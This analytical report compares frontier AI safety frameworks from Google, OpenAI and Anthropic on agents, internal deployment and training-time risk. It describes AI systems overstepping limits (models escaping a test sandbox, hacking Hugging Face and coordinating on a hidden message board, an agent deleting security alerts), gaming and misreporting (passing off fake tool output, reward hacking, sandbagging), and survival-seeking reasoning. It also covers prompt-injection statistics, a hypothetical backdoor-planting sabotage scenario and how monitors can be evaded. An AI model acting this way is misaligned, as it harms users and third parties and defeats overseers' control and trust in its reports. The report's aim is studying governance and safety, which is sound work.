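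In version 3.1 of its framework, Google applies "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that its tests also cover systems that people will probably build with the model. The general abilities it has to assess include agency and tool use, alongside reasoning and scientific understanding. Google does not state that a test result is only a lower bound, but it sets alert thresholds below each Critical Capability Level so that a model should trigger a warning before reaching the level itself.

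Google's rule for repeat testing fits this problem less well. It depends on gains in capability, which Google checks for at the end of each round of additional training, but a customer can improve a model's scaffolding without any training or new version. Google could still notice the improvement, because it says it learns from monitoring after release and may test more often if progress outruns its safety buffer. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions fits better, because a significant new feature can lead OpenAI to retest an existing model.

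The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a test can clear a model only under specific conditions, which the developer should state. For example, the developer would declare that a model is below a threshold with a certain set of safeguards, a certain quality of scaffolding and no fine-tuning, and would test again if any of these changed.

OpenAI's practice has sometimes been looser. When it replaced GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3 inside Operator, OpenAI gave the new agent o3's ratings, which were below High in all three tracked categories, and noted that the agent had received minimal additional training. Reusing the ratings is reasonable if OpenAI had already tested o3 with a browser as good as Operator's. But the amount of additional training doesn't account for Operator's tools, which are what make it a different system from o3.

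### OpenAI's split of autonomy

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework split the beta's single autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, so it has capability thresholds and OpenAI measures it at each deployment the framework covers. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, for which OpenAI commits to studying the threat, developing tests and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". OpenAI also added research categories, including one for models that undermine their safeguards.

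| Category | Status | What it covers | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Accelerating AI research, including research that improves the system itself | Security controls at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | A series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | A safeguards report on misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
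| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and breaking the law to a degree that causes severe harm | Conversion to a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models, or planting flaws in safeguard code | Proof that the safeguards withstand the behavior, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |

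OpenAI describes its responses for the research categories as "potential." None of these categories has its own High or Critical threshold, so it is unclear how capable a model would have to be before OpenAI had to respond.

The objection is that OpenAI demoted autonomy just as agents were reaching customers. Operator had been on sale for less than three months, and OpenAI wrote in version 2 that its systems were "increasingly agentic". According to the blogger thezvi, autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and a newly published benchmark suggested that models were close to being able to replicate. The blogger's more basic complaint was that OpenAI defends only against harms it can describe in detail, which won't work against a system that finds ways to cause harm that nobody listed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, commented on the framework as a whole.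 She told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies downgraded risks just as AI systems approached them.

OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI argued that self-improvement meets this standard because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse, and because it needs different tests from the rest of autonomy. It judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication "not yet sufficiently mature", but said they deserved more research and could qualify later.

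Goldman and Kahn reported that several experts praised the stronger emphasis on replication and on evading safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* presented the research categories as additions, as did OpenAI's announcement, which said the company was "introducing" them. This is accurate for undermining safeguards, since the beta had no such category. But calling replication an addition omits that the beta had a Critical threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves in the wild, and version 2 does not.

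The strongest part of OpenAI's argument is that autonomy is often a means to some other harm. Version 2 still covers autonomous action within its tracked categories. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes it, and a model also reaches Critical in biology if it could make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI also warns that a model combining High cyber capability with long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's defenses against every other risk.

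The argument from immaturity is weaker, because OpenAI could already measure at least part of the risk in January 2025. It had run a replication test on Operator, with ten attempts at each task and a published grading rule. Six months later, the system card for its next major agent product contained no replication test. The demotion therefore left readers unable to compare one agent with the next on this ability.

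### Safeguards against a misaligned model

Version 2 has an appendix on how OpenAI might protect against a model that causes severe harm on its own. It covers both a misaligned model and one that an adversary has subverted, so an agent hijacked by a prompt injection belongs here too. For every plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI has to support at least one of five claims:

- The model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously. The evidence would be tests of long-range autonomy.
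- The model applies human values even in unfamiliar situations. Testers would try to provoke deception or scheming, and OpenAI would look for signs of either in past use.
- The model follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out the harm. Counterevidence would include attempts to escape a container or lies told to appease a user.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to stop harm. For example, a second model watches the agent, a human approves its actions, and a log that nobody can edit records them. Testers would pretend to be a hostile agent, or train one, and see whether the monitors catch it.
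- The system around the model prevents the harm by limiting internet access, credentials, files and memory. Testers would try to break these limits, and would check whether the model can get past weaker versions of them.

The first claim gets harder to make as time horizons grow. The second and third depend on observing good behavior, which is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested. The last two don't require trust in the model, which suits agents, but too many restrictions stop the product from working. For example, an agent without internet access or a payment card can't buy shoes. Oversight reduces usefulness less, but its quality depends on how much the monitors miss.

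The blogger thezvi thinks this amounts to assuming that the model might be misaligned and finding a practical reason not to worry. Thezvi accepts monitoring and containment as a backup but calls them "madness" as the main plan, particularly for a general release. OpenAI's list allows a developer to argue that the model is aligned but doesn't require it, since any one of the five claims is enough for a given route. How often OpenAI has to use the list may matter more in practice, because the only guideline that makes it mandatory at High concerns cyber-capable models in large-scale internal use.

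Google's corresponding provision applies at a lower level of capability. In April 2026 it defined a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, a new kind of threshold below its critical ones. A model reaches this level when it can learn enough about its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then reviews the misalignment risk periodically and before any external release. Its possible safeguards, which resemble OpenAI's, are limiting the model's access, monitoring, auditing and alignment training. It can also accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

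### What the system cards report

OpenAI assessed Operator under the beta framework, before the split. Operator's new ability was controlling a browser, so OpenAI reran only the tests that this could plausibly affect, which were autonomous replication and the use of biological tools. Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity. On the replication test, it rented a powerful server in 60% of runs but scored no more than 10% on the main tasks overall, so OpenAI rated its autonomy Low. It completed only 1% of the biology tasks. In one, it reached the web page with a virus's genetic sequence in all ten runs but miscopied the sequence every time.

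Those ratings were fair for Operator as OpenAI released it, but they depended partly on its trouble reading strings of letters from a screen. An agent that could reliably copy and paste text would not have that problem.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a broader product, released in July 2025, that combined a browser, a command line, a research tool and access to users' files and email. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold, which is being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to that threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it.

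The tools seem to have been part of the reason. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that the agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that didn't involve finding and combining sources, and better on tasks that did. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended mostly on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI's seven expert testers thought the agent could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skill and judgment.

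The High rating triggered safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse any request for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked all of the agent's traffic, including calls to outside tools, for biology content and passed what it found to a reasoning model that could block the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material. OpenAI also reviewed and banned accounts, paid researchers to find jailbreaks, and planned a program to give vetted scientists fuller answers.

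Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a research group, tested the product for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the defenses relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

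These are essentially the API controls from the chat era, extended to tool calls. They fit OpenAI's threat model, in which an attacker has to question the model persistently for weeks or months, leaving time to detect and ban them. They do little about an agent that misbehaves without a malicious user. In one of SecureBio's tests, the agent couldn't install a biological design tool, so it wrote its own substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's results. OpenAI's own criteria count a lie like this against the claim that a model follows instructions, but the card lists it among the biology results. OpenAI's biology guideline requires safeguards only against misuse, so the company was not obliged to follow up on the lie. In cybersecurity and self-improvement, the agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High capability threshold.

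The controls designed specifically for agents, such as confirmations and defenses against injection, appear in a separate part of the card on product risks. A stolen card number is far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so the framework didn't require them. OpenAI's tests of the model alone, without its monitors, produced mixed results:

| Test (higher is better) | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
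|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores planted instructions in the browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT agent ignored more planted instructions than either version of Operator, but it did worse than the o3 version on the other four tests. It asked for confirmation every time before a financial transaction, which matters more than the average. To limit the damage if planted instructions succeeded, OpenAI switched off the agent's memory and restricted its command line to downloading certain images and datasets.

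Anthropic had offered computer use in a 2024 beta, before OpenAI did. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, the success of prompt injection depended heavily on the setting, according to results reproduced on the website Superalign. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, with or without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so attacks must have kept failing in some test scenarios. Even so, an attacker who controls a popular website can try far more than 200 times.

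TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported a similar pattern for GPT-5.6. Injections that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often than those typed directly into the chat, which rarely worked.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, as a computer-using agent. According to Fortune, Astra solved every challenge in ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.5%. In another finding about misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra handled harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or a violent attack, more safely than Sol when acting as an agent.

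At the end of that month, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. OpenAI described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities, which may be true of the weights. But an always-on agent has more time to act, and more chances to encounter a planted instruction, than one that stops when its task is finished. Whether Astra's ratings hold for dots depends on whether the original tests gave the model comparable tools and running time.

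## Models used inside the company for AI research

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own agents. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share may be off, but the increase is hard to doubt.

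A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Several of the API controls are of little use during that time. The company has already vetted the users and is unlikely to ban its own researchers, and refusals get in the way of staff who study dangerous requests. An internal agent also has access to things customers don't get, such as training code, computing clusters, and the tests the company uses to judge whether its next model is safe.

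### How an unreleased model can do harm

One danger is sabotage by the model itself, which Anthropic calls high-stakes misalignment. The company worries that a model's actions could permanently raise the odds of a global catastrophe. It expects the problem to appear first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

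Suppose a company asks a misaligned agent to rewrite the program that filters training data for its next model. The agent adds a small bug that lets through a few thousand documents it wrote itself. These documents teach the next model to ignore its safety training whenever a certain phrase appears. A human reviewer approves the change, which is long and passes its tests. The change causes no immediate harm, and a filter for dangerous text would find only ordinary code. Months later, the company's tests of the new model miss the behavior because the same agent helped write the evaluation suite, which never uses the phrase.

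Models can already perform some of the technical steps needed to compromise another model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research instructed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to compromise another model by fine-tuning it, for example by inserting a backdoor or making it underperform on purpose. GPT-5.3-Codex's best of ten attempts at each task averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also scored higher than expert machine-learning practitioners.

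These were short tasks in a sandbox, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage. The scores are evidence that the model can carry out sabotage, but they don't show whether it would try without being told to, or could hide the attempt from a team that was watching. Apollo found that the model rarely acted covertly. However, it sometimes underperformed on biology or chemistry questions even when given no explicit goal that would explain this, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo noted that the gain in ability may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model being unable to do harm.

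Employees can also misuse a model. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than products do, and OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, so some staff must have access to them. An employee could plan a cyberattack with such a version, or secretly alter a model that the company is about to release.

Research could also speed up until no one could oversee it, even if neither the staff nor the model meant any harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement describes a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI's example is achieving, in four weeks, a jump as large as the one from o1 to o3. If a careful safety assessment takes six weeks, testers would finish assessing each model after its successor was in use.

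These dangers make each other worse, because a company whose research moves that fast will probably also ask models to do more of the safety analysis. Anthropic warns that a risk assessment at that stage would have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Whether staff controls are enough

In a January 2025 post, METR argued for covering internal use because AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, insiders can misuse it, and the model can act against its developer. A company that checks for danger only before a release may already have been exposed to it for months. Later that year, Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that if a company kept its best systems to itself and used them to automate research, it could pull far ahead without governments or the public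 noticing. A few people could then hold a great deal of power with little oversight.

The usual reply is that companies already have ways to control their staff. Google relies on this argument to exempt internal use from its misuse safeguards.

There is a good argument for this in biology. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if a model could help. A product with 100 million users would reach about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have an expected 0.005 on its staff, before any background checks. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security controls to withstand sophisticated insiders. Its threat model for biological weapons involved large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, so a few employees with the skill to steal one added little risk.

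The arithmetic works because the danger grows with the number of people who have access. It doesn't help with harm that takes only one person with unusual access, such as an executive who orders a hidden change to a model that millions of people will use. Anthropic addresses this case in its current recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have controls strong enough to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal usage rules. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

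Staff controls also do little to reduce risks from the model itself. An agent working under an engineer's account has the engineer's permissions but can't be screened with a background check. Google accepts this, since it has separate rules for internal use where the risk comes from misalignment or accelerated research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about insiders and how dangerous a model has to be before the rules for internal use apply.

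A better argument for lighter restrictions on internal use is that it is an easy way to find problems. A few hundred employees can stop using a model within an hour, and they know how to report odd behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

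The episode supports both sides. Restricted internal use worked as a trial, and the company caught the problem before it reached any customer. But the tests meant to justify giving people the model had missed the problem, so employees were the first to encounter it. The trial might have gone worse with an agent that had more access or hid its failures.

### What the three frameworks require

The frameworks differ most in whether the company has to act before or after its staff start using the model.

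| | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duty | High-risk internal use of a model that has reached the stealth level or a critical ML R&D level | A determination that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those already analyzed in public, or use of a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability |
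| What the company must do | Have a governance body find the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case at the critical levels | Publish an analysis within 30 days of the determination; include the model in its next Risk Report | Put safeguards against misalignment in place |
| When | Before the use begins | Possibly after the use begins | Before the use begins |
| Misuse by staff | Existing staff controls only | Plans for comprehensive logs that AI systems search for worrying behavior by insiders | No specific safeguards below Critical |
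| Faster research | Review once a model "has been used" to speed up progress, or can replace a research team | Covered in Risk Reports, with further duties at the automated R&D threshold | Security controls at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

### Google's stealth level and its late threshold

Google has the clearest checkpoint, and three levels of capability can trigger it.

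The lowest level is Google's Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control, so Google has to treat doubtful cases as having reached the level.

If Google finds in its periodic reviews that internal use is too risky, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The level covers risks of significant but not severe harm, so a review doesn't need a safety case.

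The weak point is that Google can accept the risk when a model seems very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Most of the evidence for that would come from the model's behavior in tests. But a model capable enough to trigger the review may also be good at working out when it is being tested, which would make its good behavior less informative. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, might help, as might monitoring real use, but Google doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

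The two critical levels concern research. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model reaches the acceleration level only if it has been used to accelerate AI development and progress became substantially faster than historical rates as a result.

The wording of the acceleration level creates a timing problem. Suppose Google gives its researchers a new model in January. By June, progress has clearly sped up, and in July Google concludes that the model has reached the acceleration level. The safety case that should come before high-risk internal use is now due, but researchers have already been using the model for six months in the work that the safety case is about.

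Google has some reason to measure acceleration this way. It expects speed-ups to come from models built into workflows, not from the model alone, and a laboratory test could easily miss them. A benchmark might show that a model can write good training code but not whether researchers will get results faster. Google could also start on the safety case early, when a model crosses an alert threshold. A model capable enough to speed up research would quite possibly have reached the stealth level already, which would trigger a less demanding review.

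Apart from staff misuse, the main omission in Google's framework is public disclosure. Google aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But if Google finds the risk of an internal deployment acceptable, the framework doesn't require it to tell anyone outside the company.

### Anthropic's reports on internal models

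By contrast, Anthropic has no fixed checkpoint before internal use, but the public should eventually find out about its riskiest models.

Suppose Anthropic's researchers start using a new model on 1 March. After watching how it performs, the company determines on 1 May that the model's risks significantly exceed those of any model it has publicly analyzed. An analysis of the new model is due by 31 May, three months after the researchers started using it. Even if Anthropic had made the determination on the first day, the analysis could have arrived a month later.

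The rule for large-scale, fully autonomous research leaves less to judgment, but what it covers depends on the meaning of "fully". People supervised the research that Claude led in August, so it may not count as fully autonomous, even though an agent that leads a quarter of a company's research has many opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic could still include the model because of its risks, but it would first have to determine that those risks justified doing so.

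Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research, which it has revised twice since February 2026. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If a model can't do that, Anthropic checks whether AI is progressing at twice the normal rate and whether automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

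"Double" here refers to the rate of progress, and doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a given period, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the same period would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

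The July 2026 revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed by half because easy ideas were running out, but AI tools kept the overall rate steady. Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady rate gives little reason to expect that. This makes sense for the danger of research moving faster than oversight. It is less useful for detecting how much the company depends on its models, since AI would account for half of all progress in this example without the threshold being met. Anthropic covers the danger of such dependence under its separate heading for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

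Once a model reaches the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems. If the company also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

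The reports go to people with some power to object. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each one, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside expert review is mandatory only if the model has reached the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

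### OpenAI's focus on hacking

OpenAI ties its safeguards against a misaligned internal model to hacking ability, because it worries about models that can get past sandboxes and monitoring. But a research agent may not need to hack anything. In the training-data filter example, the agent already had permission to change the code. It used programming skills and an understanding of how models learn, which are closer to what OpenAI measures under self-improvement. At the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. It treats that threshold as a sign that it should already have invested heavily in safety research and security, so that these are in place before a model reaches Critical. This is a sensible planning milestone, but it puts no check on a research agent's daily work.

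OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement avoids part of Google's timing problem. A model can reach the threshold by speeding up progress, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, or by being a superhuman research scientist, which it calls a leading indicator. A test can detect that level of ability before the model has changed the pace of research.

OpenAI's May 2026 document on its legal duties has a slightly wider scope. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The scope statement does not specify which internal cases count. One of the document's loss-of-control tiers describes a model that works about as well as an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

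### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic began writing reports on internal sabotage before its policy required them. Version 2.2 of the policy set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

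In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised, when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February and rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible.

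This is a reasonable way to handle an uncertain threshold. If the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it, the company does the work that crossing would require, so the threshold's exact position is less important to settle. Critics can also challenge the reasoning, because a report has to explain why a capable model would not sabotage a company, which a table of test scores doesn't do.

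The report is limited because Anthropic wrote it about its own model. It also covers the risk at only one moment, under one set of internal permissions. If staff later gave the model wider access to training systems, Anthropic would need to redo part of the argument. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, made such assessments regular, in the form of Risk Reports.

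### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty in the same week and handled it differently. On 5 February 2026, it published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one of them, a simulated network, the model passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability and applied its safeguards against misuse.

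High cyber capability should also have triggered the clause on internal use, which requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's staff were already using the model, and the company had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it checked the agents' work after the fact and could not stop an action in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, but took the results as a sign that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

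OpenAI argued that it didn't need such a report. In a note on the system card, it said it had recently realized that the clause was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and promised to clarify the clause in a future version.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, so the meaning of one entry in a table had become a legal question. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI told Nolan it was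 confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in version 2's table. It is in the column that describes the risk, where OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities could get past sandboxes and monitoring. The next column lists the required safeguards and does not mention autonomy.

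OpenAI can argue that the two columns belong together because the safeguards in one exist to prevent the risk in the other. Under its framework, the company chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible routes to severe harm. By this reasoning, a model that can't act alone for long enough to take such a route doesn't need safeguards against it.

But the rest of the framework fits that reading poorly. OpenAI already lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as its potential response to any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category, so a cyber clause that also required autonomy would add little except firmer language. Version 2 also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of five claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. OpenAI could have made that claim in a Safeguards Report and supported it with evidence,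 but its interpretation let it skip the report because it believed the model lacked autonomy.

The wording therefore favors the critics. Whether the model was actually dangerous is a separate question, and the evidence on its autonomy is mixed:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
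- OpenAI wrote that the model's results in the simulated network suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key to the security system and deleted the alerts that it had set off.
- The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios. In other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints, and Irregular had to restart it.
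- OpenAI found no evidence that the model tended to sabotage research or try to escape.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Those rankings don't settle the matter, because the framework requires more than finishing long coding jobs. A model would have to be able to carry out something like a major cyberattack with nobody directing it, including deceiving people where necessary. OpenAI said that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, and on the judgment of its experts and its Safety Advisory Group.

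OpenAI's position is weakest on the standard of proof. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it couldn't rule High out, but treated it as below the threshold for autonomy even though it also lacked a test that could rule that ability out. Had it used the same caution for both, it would have had to produce a safeguards report even on its own reading of the clause. The practical loss was probably small for this model, but the decision set a poor precedent for the next one. The Midas Project also argued, fairly, that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before releasing the model that triggered it.

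OpenAI's practice then went beyond its written framework. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including by its own staff. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. This can still be too slow to stop an action that takes seconds, but it gives people a chance to interrupt an agent during a long task, which the monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex was not built to do.

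By November, OpenAI was treating internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring, and it required a review before a model could move from research to staff use. If that rule had applied in February, OpenAI would have had to review GPT-5.3-Codex before its staff used it, regardless of how the clause was interpreted.

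## Models that act during training and testing

Developers train and test agents by letting them act, so a new agent has already run a great deal of code by the time employees get it. A review before staff use doesn't cover those earlier actions.

Much of this happens during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process makes behavior that scored well more likely. A coding agent might have to fix a bug and be scored on how many automatic checks the fix passes. The model uses a command line, as it would for a customer, but nobody needs the fix. Capability tests work in much the same way, except that the developer only records the score and doesn't change the model's weights.

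Training and testing are not external deployment, because nobody outside the company has access to the model, or internal deployment in the usual sense, because no employee is using it to get work done. Developers also often turn off refusals and filters, because a test can't measure hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. This is sound testing practice, but it means that a company runs its most capable models on some of its most dangerous tasks with few of the usual safeguards.

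A developer also has to choose the precautions for a capability test before the test has shown how dangerous the model is. If the model is stronger than expected, those precautions may be too weak.

### What OpenAI had promised for models in development

For models below the Critical threshold, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires only security controls during development, and safeguards on the models' behavior before deployment.

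For models at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development, and for development to halt until OpenAI has specified them. The safeguards also apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and they must work against insiders, outsiders and the model itself. OpenAI said it would "expect to further update" the framework before any of its models reached that level.

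The halt ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which could mean only that it has written them down. However, the separate requirement for safeguards during development means that OpenAI also has to put them into effect.

The expected update was more important than its mild wording suggests, because Version 2 sets out a High standard but no Critical one. Unless OpenAI wrote the Critical standard in advance, the first model to reach that level would trigger a halt by default.

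### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models took solutions to the benchmark from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI later found that they had also used accounts on four other services.

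According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. The company concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI had brought in, described the behavior as an attempt to get a high score rather than a longer-term scheme. METR, which investigated in August, counted about 700 agents that had joined the attack and similarly found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

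This makes the incident a case of misalignment, although a narrow one. It also fell far below the framework's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI had turned off the production filters that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Its later tests suggested that its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards is right, the company already had adequate protection for its customers but was not using it in its own laboratory.

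Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had been collaborating for months through a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

OpenAI could probably have followed every safeguard rule in version 2 and still had this incident. The prototype was for internal research only, and OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol had a High rating for cybersecurity, but the safeguards for that level apply to external and large-scale internal deployment, not to benchmark runs. OpenAI's rule on testing checkpoints during development depends on the company's forecast of the danger, which was too low in this case.

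### Astra and the first pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case to decide what could resume.

The Critical clause became relevant a few weeks later with Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability and paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside organizations that would test Astra, since a model can cause the same problems on a tester's computers as on its developer's.

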